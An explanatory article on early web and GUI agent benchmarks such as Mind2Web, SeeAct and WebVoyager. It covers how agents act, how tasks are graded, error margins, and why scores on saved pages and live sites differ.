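# WebVoyager, SeeAct and other early tests of web and GUI agents, and how much progress their scores show

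## What web agents do and how their success is counted

A web agent is a program in which an AI model operates websites on a user's behalf. The user gives an instruction, such as to find the cheapest flight on a certain day, and the model reads the pages and chooses clicks, typing and scrolling to carry it out. A GUI agent does the same in any graphical user interface, including desktop applications. Researchers built the first tests of general-purpose web and GUI agents in 2023 and 2024, as models that accept images as well as text became available.

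WebVoyager, the best known of these tests, has 643 tasks on live websites. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *WebVoyager* that their own agent completed 59.1% of them. By 2026 developers were reporting success rates above 95%, but independent checks found much lower rates for some of the same systems. How much progress these scores show depends on what a success rate measures, and that depends on how an agent works.

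### The loop, and one step of it

An agent works in a loop. At each step the model receives the instruction, a view of the current page and a record of its earlier actions, and it picks one action. Software performs the action in a browser, the page changes, and the model receives the new view. The loop runs until the model stops or exhausts its step budget, the largest number of actions the test allows on one task. He and colleagues allowed 15. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write a single step as

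a_t = π(s_t, T, {a_1, …, a_(t−1)})

Here T is the task, s_t is the page as the agent sees it at step t, the a's are actions, and π is how the agent chooses the next one. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the pages seen, the actions taken and the final answer.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test on self-hosted copies of websites, offered agents three views of a page: the HTML, which is the code the browser uses to draw the page; the accessibility tree, a shorter text outline of the page's elements made for screen readers; and a screenshot. WebArena numbers each element in the tree, so an agent that sees "[1582] Add to Cart" can reply "click [1582]". A model that works from a screenshot has to indicate a place on it. A common aid is set-of-mark prompting, in which software draws numbered boxes on the image so that the model can name an element by its number.

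Zheng and colleagues explain their agent, SeeAct, with the instruction "Rent a truck with the lowest rate". In the planning step, the model is given a screenshot of a rental site and writes, in ordinary words, that the next move is to click the "Find Your Truck" button, which starts a search. A browser cannot execute a sentence, so it needs an element in the page's code, an operation and sometimes a value. Here the element is the button, the operation is a click, and no value is needed. For a date field, the operation would be typing and the value would be the date.

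Grounding means converting the model's written description of an action into an exact element, operation and value. The operation and value are fairly easy to extract from the description, but the element is harder. A page can hold hundreds of elements, some with no text of their own and some with identical text, such as a row of "Schedule" buttons. An agent can therefore have a correct plan and still fail because it clicked the wrong button. A success rate alone does not distinguish that failure from one in which the agent could not work out what to do.

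### From toy pages to any website

Agents that operate web pages are older than the models that now drive them. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents to complete web tasks with low-level mouse and keyboard actions, using both imitation of human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Later groups trained agents on MiniWoB, a collection of toy pages from this line of work. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task in the extended version, MiniWoB++. The team behind ChatGPT agent later gave its computer-use component the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

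Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built something closer to a real site: a simulated shop with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers. The shop has only four types of page (search, results, item and item detail), and the agent can only type a search or press a button. When it buys something, a program calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

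reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Suppose an agent is told to buy a waterproof sneaker with soft soles, in black and blue, for less than $90. The instruction contains two attributes, one option (the color) and a price limit. If the agent buys an otherwise suitable sneaker in the wrong color, it earns three quarters of the reward, but Yao and colleagues count only a reward of exactly 1 as a success. Their best agent earned 62.4 points out of 100 on average but succeeded on only 28.7% of the instructions, while human experts earned 82.1 and succeeded on 59.6%.

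Real pages are much larger than those in either environment. Deng and colleagues counted an average of 1,135 elements per page on the 137 popular websites in Mind2Web, against 38 in WebShop. A text-only language model would have to read the whole page as code, which was either impossible or too expensive, so they had a small model rank the elements first and showed the large model only the top candidates.

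Images offered a way around this. Zheng and colleagues measured one page at 186,490 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) as HTML, and at 1,445 tokens as an image for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of late 2023. HTML also omits what the pictures on a page show, and designers lay out pages for human eyes. GPT-4V also needed no training on a particular site. Nobody can collect training examples for every website, so an agent for arbitrary sites has to handle pages it has never seen. Zheng and colleagues found that large models, given only instructions and examples, handled unfamiliar sites better than smaller models trained for the job, though the smaller models kept an edge on sites from their training data. This result made an agent for any website a plausible goal.

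### Saved pages, copied sites and live sites

A tester has to put the agent somewhere, and there are broadly three choices.

An offline test uses saved pages. Deng and colleagues had people carry out tasks on real sites, saved every page along the way, and scored an agent by whether it chose the same element and operation as the person at each step. Such a test is cheap to run, safe and exactly repeatable. But the agent can't leave the recorded path, because no other pages were saved, so a sensible alternative route counts as an error. This affects whole-task scores most, since a single mismatch fails the task. If an agent matched the recording on 90% of steps, and its misses were independent, it would match all of a seven-step recording only 48% of the time.

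A sandbox test gives the agent working copies of websites, or of a desktop, that the tester hosts and can reset. WebArena has a shop, a forum, a code repository and a content management system, with data imported from real sites. OSWorld provides a similar sandbox for desktop applications. The agent may take any route, and it can place orders or delete reviews without harming anyone. However, replicating a modern website is so much work that a sandbox contains only a few, which limits variety.

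A live test sends the agent to public websites as they are on the day. This setting is the closest to actual use, with the pop-ups, advertisements and redesigns that copies of sites lack, but it is also the hardest to repeat. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, rechecked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks from 2023 and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Testers respond by updating dates and replacing tasks that no longer work, so two groups running the same live test a year apart can end up with somewhat different tasks. Testers also exclude some sites and actions. He and colleagues skipped sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), and Zheng and colleagues did not let their agent make final submissions, so neither score covers completing a purchase.

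### Who decides that a task succeeded

A person or a program then judges whether each attempt completed the task. The success rate is the share of tasks judged complete.

Human reviewers look through the screenshots and actions and mark the task as completed or not. They can recognize an unusual route or an answer in unexpected wording, and researchers generally treat their verdict as the reference. Human review is slow and expensive, and reviewers do not always agree. When He and colleagues had three people judge each of 300 trajectories, their agreement before discussion was 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

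A judge model reads the trajectory and gives the verdict in place of a human reviewer. It can evaluate hundreds of attempts, on open-ended tasks as well as simple ones. It can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for instance by accepting a confidently worded final answer that the screenshots do not support. Testers check a judge by its agreement rate, the share of trajectories on which it reaches the same verdict as people.

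A coded check is a program that tests the final answer or the state of the site. If the task is to place an order, the program tests whether the order exists. The same outcome is always judged the same way, however the agent reached it. But somebody has to write a check for each task, and a correct result counts as a failure if it comes in a form the programmer did not foresee. On live sites, a changed address or menu can also break the check. For these reasons, coded checks are used mostly in sandboxes.

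The choice of scoring method can substantially change an agent's success rate. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 web-agent trajectories and compared their verdicts with those of automatic methods. For the same runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on WebArena tasks, the success rate was 55.1% according to the experts, 30.8% according to the coded check, and 64.1% according to a judge model reading accessibility trees. Lù and Kazemnejad found that coded checks tend to undercount successes, so a low score on a sandbox test is not necessarily more accurate.

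### What a score belongs to

A success rate depends on the scaffold, the task set and the judge as well as the model. The scaffold is the software around the model that controls what it is shown, which actions it can take, its memory and its retries.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran several models on Online-Mind2Web, a live test of 300 tasks, using two scaffolds, SeeAct and Browser-Use, an open-source framework. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so the ranking of the two companies could depend on which scaffold a tester used. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name.

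The step limit also affects the score. OpenAI's agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots on a single task when Xue and colleagues tested it, and many of those attempts would have ended early under WebVoyager's original limit of 15 steps. The choice of judge matters too. He and colleagues scored the same runs of their GPT-4V agent with three different judge models and got 55.1%, 57.1% and 63.0%. If an earlier system scored 55% and a later one 63%, the whole difference may therefore come from a more lenient judge.

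### How large a difference has to be

Even with all of that held fixed, chance remains. A test contains a limited number of tasks, and another draw of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. If an agent completes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

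and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that on either side. SeeAct completed 51.1% of 90 live tasks when a person did the grounding for it. So p(1 − p) is 0.511 × 0.489, or about 0.25. Dividing by 90 gives 0.00278, whose square root is 0.053. The standard error is 5.3 percentage points and the margin is about 10.

The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), so its margin is wider than the margin for either score alone. The last column below assumes two agents with similar scores.

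| Test | Tasks | Score | 95% margin (points) | 95% margin for a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct's live test | 90 | 51.1% | ±10.3 | ±14.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web (Operator) | 300 | 61.3% | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |
| WebVoyager, 2024 | 643 | 59.1% | ±3.8 | ±5.4 |
| WebVoyager, at a score of 95% | 643 | 95.0% | ±1.7 | ±2.4 |

Kapoor and colleagues report that on Online-Mind2Web, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to run and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, yet their scores were only two points apart. With 300 tasks, that difference is well within the margin of error. On WebVoyager, scores rose from 59% to 95%. The margin of error for that difference is about 4 points, so luck with the tasks cannot explain the rise, and either the agents improved or something else changed.

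Comparing two agents task by task is more precise than comparing their totals, because agents tend to find the same tasks hard and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between two agents' results is 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores reduces the 7.8 points for 300 tasks to about 5.5. However, the calculation requires both agents' results on every task, not just their published totals.

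The formula treats tasks as independent, which can make its margins too narrow. WebVoyager's tasks come in groups of 40 to 45 per website, so a single site that starts to block an agent could lower its score by nearly 7 points. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. The formula also becomes less reliable near 0% or 100%. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) instead uses the Wilson interval, which stays between those limits. For a score of 95% on 643 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 96.4%, only slightly different from the simple formula's result.

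Readers often have to do this arithmetic themselves. *FlyAOC* (2026) points out that the papers that introduced WebArena and OSWorld gave their scores without confidence intervals. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also separates the variation between easy and hard tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and an agent that has an even chance on every task would both score about 50% in a single run, and only repeated attempts can tell them apart.

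## Tests on saved pages, and the same agents on live sites

Mind2Web, the first large test of general-purpose web agents, used saved pages. Deng and colleagues released it in June 2023 with 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and a recording of one person completing each task. About six months later, Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct on the same data and also ran 90 of the tasks on the live websites. Their best agent that worked without human grounding completed 3.3% of those 90 tasks on saved pages and 37.8% on live ones, and the ranking of the agents also changed.

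### What Mind2Web contains

Deng and colleagues chose three to five popular US websites in each of 31 domains, grouped under travel, shopping, service, entertainment and information. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proposed the tasks. Each worker saw ten sample tasks that ChatGPT had written for the site, only as inspiration. Workers had to state a goal without listing the steps, as in "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?"

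Workers then recorded themselves doing the accepted tasks. They practiced first and closed any pop-ups. When a worker clicked an element, the recording tool held back the click, prompted the worker to choose an operation and then performed it. For a step that would affect other people, such as posting a comment, the worker could choose a fake click, which the tool recorded without performing. Deng and colleagues reviewed all 2,411 recordings. They discarded 61, removed unnecessary steps from 187 and rewrote 390 task descriptions to fit the actions. The remaining recordings average 7.3 actions.

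This makes the data clean, but it also makes each recording a rehearsed route without pop-ups, detours or corrected mistakes. The test compares an agent that may never have seen the site with a person who has just practiced on it.

Developers can train a model on 1,009 of the tasks. The other 1,341 form three test splits:

| Split | Tasks | What the model has not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | The task. Other tasks on the same site are in the training data. |
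| Cross-website | 177 | The website. Other sites in the same domain are in the training data. |
| Cross-domain | 912 | Any site in the domain. All information and service sites are held out. |

Models did best on the cross-task split. Their step success averaged more than ten points lower on the other two splits, which were about equally hard. An unfamiliar subject added little to the difficulty of an unfamiliar site, so models seem to struggle mainly with how individual sites work.

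### Scoring a step

At each step the agent has to name an element and an operation, which can be clicking, typing or selecting an option from a menu. There are four measures:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- Operation F1 measures the overlap between the predicted operation, including any text to type, and the recorded one. It is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted words that are in the recording and R is the share of recorded words that are in the prediction. If the recording has "type New York" and the agent answers "type York", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.
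- Step success requires both the element and the operation to be right.
- Whole-task success requires every step of the task to be right.

A page's code often contains several elements that do the same thing when clicked, such as a button and the text inside it. Deng and colleagues wrote a program that finds the nearest clickable element around the recorded element and accepts every visible element inside its borders. They checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that the rule worked. The rule does not cover different routes to the goal.

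The history given to the agent at each step comes from the recording, regardless of what the agent chose. If it picks the wrong link at step 2, it still starts step 3 on the right page with a correct history. A wrong choice therefore does not affect later steps, and the agent has no chance to notice and correct it.

### MindAct: rank the elements, then choose

Deng and colleagues also built MindAct, an agent for the dataset. A cleaning program first removes elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which cuts the average page by about half, to 580 elements. DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, then scores each remaining element on how well it fits the task and the earlier actions. The 50 highest-scoring elements go to a larger model.

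The larger model answers multiple-choice questions. It sees five candidates at a time plus the option "none", and the candidates it picks go into new groups until only one is left or the model has rejected them all. Deng and colleagues tested three sizes of Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. The smallest had a step success rate of 41.0% on the cross-task split when it chose from a list, compared with 17.5% when it had to write out the element.

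The larger model can choose the right element only if the ranking model includes it among the 50 candidates. The ranking model did so 88.9% of the time on the cross-task split and about 85% of the time on the other two.

The largest of the three Flan-T5 models trained on Mind2Web's recordings had a step success rate of 52.0% on the cross-task split, 38.9% on cross-website and 39.6% on cross-domain. GPT-4, given three worked examples but not trained on the recordings, scored 36.2%, 30.1% and 26.4% on samples of 50 tasks per split. GPT-3.5 scored below 20% on most splits, partly because it tended to answer "none", with the explanation that the task could not be finished on the current page.

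No model's whole-task success rate exceeded 7.1% on any split. Deng and colleagues pointed out that agents usually made at least one error per task, but they also warned that valid alternative routes could be marked wrong. They suggested running agents on real websites with human help, as SeeAct's developers did.

### SeeAct: describe the action, then find the element

Zheng and colleagues first matched the saved pages with screenshots and checked that the pages had rendered correctly. The resulting dataset, Multimodal-Mind2Web, has 1,013 test tasks. SeeAct's planning stage prompts GPT-4V to identify the page, review its previous actions, examine the screenshot in detail and describe one next action in words. The model's input at this stage does not include the page's code.

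For the grounding stage, Zheng and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Element attributes.** GPT-4V states the element's type and its exact visible text, and a program searches the page's code for a match. If there are several matches, GPT-4V chooses among them. This breaks down when an element has no text or when the relevant text belongs to a neighboring element.
- **Textual choices.** MindAct's ranking model supplies 50 candidates, and GPT-4V sees them as snippets of code in groups of 17 lettered options, plus "none". When several options are identical, it tends to take the first.
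- **Numbered boxes.** This is set-of-mark prompting, applied to the same 50 candidates. GPT-4V replies with a number, or with "NA" if the element it wants has no box.

The comparison includes an "oracle", a person who reads GPT-4V's description and picks the element it refers to. The oracle's score estimates how well the agent could do if grounding never failed. The table gives step success on 30 tasks from each split.

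| Grounding method | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Numbered boxes | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Textual choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human oracle | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Each split has only 30 tasks, so the small differences between attributes and boxes could be chance. The gap between textual choices and the oracle is at least 20 points on every split. GPT-4V often failed to find the element even after describing the recorded action well enough for a person to find it.

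Numbered boxes had worked well on ordinary photographs, so their poor result was a surprise. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps on which GPT-4V had described the right action but given the wrong number. In 54% of them, the element had no box, and GPT-4V made up a number when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46%, it found the right box but gave the number of a neighboring one. The failures in the first group began with the software that proposed the candidates, because even a correct "NA" would not have completed the step.

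On the full test set, SeeAct using GPT-4V with textual choices reached step success rates of 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% on the three splits. Flan-T5, a text-only model fine-tuned on the recordings, did better on the same saved pages, with 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9%.

### The same 90 tasks on live sites

For the live test, Zheng and colleagues connected the agents to a real browser and had a person watch each attempt, prevent harmful actions and decide whether the agent had completed the task. They updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked because a site had changed. The table compares whole-task success in the two settings, with the number of tasks in parentheses. The middle column counts a task as complete even if one step differs from the recording.

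| Agent | Saved pages, all steps match | Saved pages, one mismatch allowed | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 4.4% (4) | 24.4% (22) | 8.9% (8) |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% (1) | 12.2% (11) | 13.3% (12) |
| SeeAct, textual choices | 3.3% (3) | 12.2% (11) | 37.8% (34) |
| SeeAct, human oracle | 13.3% (12) | 27.8% (25) | 51.1% (46) |

Every agent did better on live sites than on saved pages, and their ranking changed. Flan-T5 completed four tasks on saved pages and GPT-4 completed one, but on live sites Flan-T5 completed eight and GPT-4 twelve. This reversal could be luck, because the live difference is 4.4 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 9. SeeAct with textual choices went from slightly behind Flan-T5 on saved pages to far ahead on live sites, where it completed 34 tasks to Flan-T5's eight. That difference is 29 points with a margin of about 12, which luck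 does not explain.

Allowing one mismatch raises the scores on saved pages but does not correct the ranking. Flan-T5 then scores twice as high as SeeAct with textual choices, although it completed less than a quarter as many tasks on live sites.

Flan-T5 had trained on recordings by the same pool of workers with the same tool, so it had probably learned how those workers tended to do things, which helps when the score measures agreement with another of their recordings. On a live site, an agent has to cope with the results of its own actions, and GPT-4V had some ability to do this that tests on saved pages could not measure. In one case, after a site rejected a phone number the agent had typed earlier, GPT-4V noticed the error message and planned to correct the number before going on.

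Some of SeeAct's advantage in the live test may have come from the extra actions it was allowed. The version with textual choices could also press Enter and declare the task finished, and the oracle version could scroll. Flan-T5 and text-only GPT-4 could only click, type and select. It is hard to tell how many of the 34 tasks depended on the extra actions.

The 51.1% score measures how often GPT-4V's plans were good enough to complete a task when a person did the grounding, which meant reading each of GPT-4V's descriptions, working out which element it referred to and carrying out the action. The agent that did its own grounding scored 37.8%, and even that agent had some help. People closed pop-up advertisements, and a ranking model trained on Mind2Web supplied its list of candidate elements.

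### Why a single recording undercounts

One task was to find a database of natural products. The person who recorded it clicked "More" and then, on the next page, "Natural products database". GPT-4V chose a link on the first page called "Natural products information", which led to the same place in fewer steps. On saved pages this counts as an error, and the whole task fails. The same happens if an agent fills in a form's fields in a different order from the recording.

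Smaller habits can also affect scores. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a web agent that clicked on a text field before typing in it, as many people do. Mind2Web's recordings leave out that click, so it counted as a mismatch. When the agent's choices were compared directly with the recorded targets, it also lost credit for picking an element that did the same thing but was nested deeper in the page's code.

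Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, give a formal account of the problem. At any point in a task there is a set of valid actions, and the recording contains one of them. A match is therefore good evidence that an action was right, but a mismatch is weak evidence that it was wrong. Let M be the probability that the agent picks the recorded action, and η the probability that it picks a different valid one. The probability that its action is valid is M + η, but the test measures only M. They prove that live success J satisfies

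J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

where H is the largest number of steps and C measures how far the pages the agent visits differ from those in the recordings. C is 1 if there is no difference and grows as the agent strays. The proof assumes that a task fails only if some action was invalid, and that the agent never reaches a kind of page that the recordings lack.

Suppose two agents each match the recording on 62% of steps on saved pages, with seven steps and C equal to 1. If all of the first agent's mismatches are real errors, then η is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 − 7 × 0.38, which is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. If 30 of the second agent's 38 percentage points of mismatch are valid alternatives, the right-hand side is 1 − 7 × 0.08, or 44%.

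*UItron* (2025) found the same gap on phones. It compared similar tasks on Chinese mobile apps in recorded and live form, and the same models consistently scored higher on the live versions. The paper attributes this to a live agent's ability to explore and recover from mistakes.

### What the compounding of steps explains

A low score for whole tasks can also come from multiplication. With the oracle, SeeAct's step success was about 62%, and a typical task has seven steps. If the steps were independent, the probability of matching all seven would be

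0.62^7 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%. The observed figure was 13.3%, nearly four times as high. One possible conclusion is that the steps are not independent: the agent gets some tasks right from beginning to end and makes several errors in others, so that its errors bunch together.

But tasks differ in length, and this alone can account for most of the difference. Of the 90 tasks, 37 took the person who recorded them one to four actions, 35 took five to nine, and 18 took ten to eighteen. Suppose that the tasks in these groups have exactly 3, 7 and 14 steps, which gives an average of 6.8. With independent steps, the expected number of complete matches is

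37 × 0.62^3 + 35 × 0.62^7 + 18 × 0.62^14 ≈ 8.8 + 1.2 + 0.0 = 10.1

That is 11% of the tasks, two tasks fewer than the observed 13.3%. Nearly all the matches come from the short tasks, which the calculation with seven steps leaves out. Applied to each agent's average step success over the three splits, the same method predicts about two tasks for SeeAct with textual choices (three were observed), three for Flan-T5 (four observed) and one for GPT-4 (one observed).

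The 90 tasks therefore give little reason to think that errors on saved pages cluster, though the numbers are too small to rule it out. Independence is also more plausible here than in live use, because the test returns the agent to the recorded path after every step, whereas on a live site an early mistake stays in place. Zheng and colleagues found that all four agents did worse on longer tasks and that the gap between textual choices and the oracle widened, which they attributed to grounding errors affecting later steps.

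With the same three task lengths and independent steps, an agent would have to get about 89% of its steps right to complete 51% of the tasks. On saved pages, SeeAct with the oracle matched the recorded action on only 62% of steps. If these assumptions are roughly correct, most of the steps counted as errors on saved pages were either valid alternatives or mistakes that GPT-4V could undo on a live site. The human judge and the replaced tasks may also explain some of the difference.

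### When saved pages are still useful

Accepting more than one answer can improve a saved-page test. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes an offline test of desktop and web tasks in which people listed several valid actions for each step. Its step scores rose together with success in live operation when agents were limited to 15 steps. A higher limit gives an agent more room to recover from its errors, which step scores do not measure.

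Saved pages also work better for comparing similar models than very different ones. Yang and colleagues tested successive versions of their own models on recorded phone tasks and in a working phone environment, and found that the two scores had a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.89 for versions whose training kept them close to the starting model, and 0.63 for versions trained without that constraint. Flan-T5 and GPT-4V differ much more than two versions of one model, so it is less surprising that saved pages ranked them wrongly.

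Researchers still use Multimodal-Mind2Web. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) lists published step success on the cross-task split: 52.0% for MindAct, 40.2% for SeeAct and 60.4% for Aguvis 7B, a model that works from screenshots. These systems chose among different sets of candidates, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Aguvis 7B scored 37.7% when Yang and colleagues ran it themselves on a version of the test in which they had corrected errors and rewritten the action histories.

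Scores have also risen little. On the corrected version, GPT-5 with a specialized grounding model reached 47.7% on the cross-task split, less than the score published in 2023 for MindAct, which used a fine-tuned Flan-T5. On this kind of test, a model trained on the recordings has an advantage that has little to do with completing tasks, and a capable model gets no credit for steps that differ from the recorded ones. The lower score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is a worse web agent.

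### Grounding since SeeAct

Grounding has improved greatly. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced SeeAct's lists and boxes with UGround, a separate model that takes a description and a screenshot and returns the coordinates to click. They trained it on 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots. On ScreenSpot, a test with 1,272 instructions such as closing a window, GPT-4 found the right spot 16.2% of the time, and the original UGround found it 73.3% of the time. Later versions reached 86.3% and 89.4%.

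General-purpose models have since caught up. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test that includes engineering and scientific software. On the fine-grained pointing tasks in *PointerBench* (2026), GPT-5 averages 23.0% and Claude Fable 5 averages 83.2%, though Fable 5 scores 69.6% on the part that involves text. Somewhat older models were still weak at spatial reasoning. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the right target on 32.4% of spatial items, while people picked it on 96.9% under slightly different rules.

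Better grounding has raised Mind2Web scores less than SeeAct's oracle results would suggest. With GPT-4 as the planner, replacing textual choices with UGround raised average element accuracy from 42.3% to 44.8%. A newer UGround with GPT-4o reached 49.1%. SeeAct's human oracle had reached between 66% and 73%, on a smaller sample. Gou and colleagues examined 60 failures from each test split and found that most came from planning. The planner had described either the wrong element or the right one too vaguely for even a person to identify it.

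The difference may come partly from what counts as grounding. A person acting as the oracle can look at the page and guess what an imprecise description meant. If that happened in SeeAct's tests, the oracle was correcting some weaknesses in GPT-4V's plans as well as its grounding, and a perfect grounding model would not have brought the autonomous agent to 51.1%.

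## WebVoyager: 643 tasks on fifteen live websites

WebVoyager is the name of both an agent built on GPT-4V and the 643 tasks on which He and colleagues, from Zhejiang University, Westlake University and the Chinese company Tencent, tested it. Unlike SeeAct, the agent has no trained ranking model to propose elements, and it has to deal with pop-ups itself, whereas people closed pop-up advertisements for SeeAct on live sites. The agent scored 59.1% in 2024, which is the starting point for the scores of other agents that developers have since run on these tasks.

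### How the agent works

The agent operates a browser window of 1,024 by 768 pixels with a single tab. Before each step, a program called GPT-4V-Act searches the page's code for elements that a user can click or type into and draws a numbered black box around each one, a technique called set-of-mark prompting. It finds these elements using fixed rules about element types, so it needs no second model. SeeAct's numbered boxes did badly partly because they covered only 50 candidate elements. GPT-4V-Act marks most of the interactive elements on the screen, so it should leave out the needed element less often.

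Along with the screenshot, the model receives text giving each numbered element's type, the words inside it and sometimes a label meant for screen readers. The software keeps only the three most recent observations, because too many might confuse the model, but it keeps the full record of the model's earlier thoughts and actions. The model then writes a brief thought and chooses one of seven actions.

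| Action | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Click | Clicks the element with the given number |
| Type | Clears a text field, types new text and presses Enter |
| Scroll | Moves the page, or one scrollable part of it, up or down |
| Wait | Gives the page time to load |
| GoBack | Returns to the previous page |
| Google | Opens Google Search, for when the agent is stuck on a site |
| ANSWER | Ends the run and gives the user an answer |

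The agent cannot analyze videos or drag anything, so it cannot use controls such as sliders. If an action causes an error, the software shows the model the error message and asks for another action, but the failed attempt still counts as one of the 15 steps. A task unfinished at the limit counts as a failure, according to the project's documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

### The Apple task

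The WebVoyager paper illustrates its agent with a task on Apple's website. The user wants a Smart Folio, an iPad cover, and asks for the pickup location closest to zip code 90038 in Los Angeles.

The agent first has to find the product. *WebVoyager's Architecture*, a lesson in an Educative online course, gives the sample action of typing "Smart Folio for iPad" into element 17. The software presses Enter automatically, so a single step fills in the search field and starts the search. The agent then has to reach the product's pickup information and enter the zip code. After every action, it receives a new screenshot with numbered elements. When the store's name appears, the agent chooses ANSWER and replies "Apple Tower Theatre". In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues described this run as an optimal path with no redundant actions, and added that many other runs had some.

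The agent finds and reports a fact without ordering anything, and the answer depends on which stores have the cover in stock that day. Other published runs have the same form, and some are very short. On Wolfram Alpha, a site that does calculations, the agent had to simplify a polynomial with six terms. In three steps, it typed in the polynomial, scrolled down and gave the correct answer, (x − 4)^5 + 3(x − 4)^3 + 7.

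### How the tasks were made

The fifteen websites cover shopping, travel, news, sports, cooking, education, reference works and software. No task requires a login, so none involves an inbox, a bank account or a saved order.

He and colleagues wrote the tasks in three rounds. They first rewrote selected tasks from Mind2Web for five of the sites: Google Flights, Google Maps, Google Search, Booking and Wolfram Alpha. They then gave samples of these to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which generated about 100 new tasks. People checked every new task, rewrote some, and made sure the answer was available on the site. In the last round, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo more varied samples, and it generated the remaining tasks. People again checked that the tasks had answers and did not repeat each other.

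To check for repetition, He and colleagues used a language model to measure the similarity between the tasks in each of the 206,403 possible pairs. Only 49 pairs had a similarity above 0.8, and another 140 fell between 0.7 and 0.8. People reviewed all 189 of these pairs and accepted them.

Tasks can differ in subject and still be similar in difficulty. The project's documentation includes a sample prompt for generating more tasks with GPT-4. It specifies tasks with a clear goal that "should not require complicated web page operations". It also excludes videos and discourages tasks that need a lot of past information, because finding it takes too much scrolling and page-turning. The published examples mostly fit this description. One is to find a green Xbox controller rated above four stars, and another is to find a baked salmon recipe that takes less than 30 minutes. A task on the sports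 site ESPN is to find how many NBA teams there are and which have "New" in their names, which a model could answer from memory. In a less typical task, on the Cambridge Dictionary site, the agent had to take an easy quiz about animals and report its score, which was 6 out of 6.

People kept only tasks with an answer on the site, so the test also does not measure whether an agent can recognize an impossible request.

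### Tasks without a fixed answer

WebVoyager includes a reference answer for every task, labeled "golden" or "possible". A golden answer is a complete list of acceptable responses that should stay correct for at least a short time. About 143 of the tasks (22.3%) have one. The other 500 have a "possible" answer, which was correct at the time of the experiments but isn't the only correct one. Some of these tasks are open-ended, such as writing a summary. Others have too many valid answers to list, or involve information that changes, such as the price of a flight.

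A program cannot score most WebVoyager tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one, because correct answers change. Two agents run a month apart can give different hotel prices and both be correct. A reviewer therefore has to judge from the screenshots whether an answer was right on the day of the run.

The reviewer also has to decide how much an answer must contain. One Google Flights task asks for a one-way flight from Dublin to Athens and an analysis of the price graph for the next two months. The agent replied that it had analyzed the graph, which "shows the trends for flight prices". WebVoyager presents this run as a success, although the answer doesn't describe the trends. A stricter reviewer would have failed it, and in a test with 500 tasks of this kind, reviewers could disagree about many of them.

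### What the agent and its rivals scored

Human reviewers judged that the agent had completed 59.1% of the 643 tasks. In He and colleagues' first version of the test, an expert took about a minute to judge each task and could judge most of them from the final screenshot alone.

The WebVoyager paper compares the agent with two alternatives. A text-only version, which used GPT-4 to read each page's accessibility tree, completed 40.1% of the tasks. GPT-4 (All Tools), an OpenAI product from October 2023 that combined image reading, web browsing and code analysis, completed 30.8%. The first version of the paper, from January 2024, had only 300 tasks, and on those the agent scored 55.7%, the text-only version 39.0% and GPT-4 (All Tools) 32.7%. Each score changed by less than four points when the number of tasks more than doubled.

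| Website | GPT-4 (All Tools) | Text-only agent | WebVoyager agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 60.5% | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| Coursera | 31.0% | 23.8% | 73.8% |
| Google Maps | 53.7% | 61.0% | 70.7% |
| Apple | 44.2% | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 25.6% | 62.8% | 65.1% |
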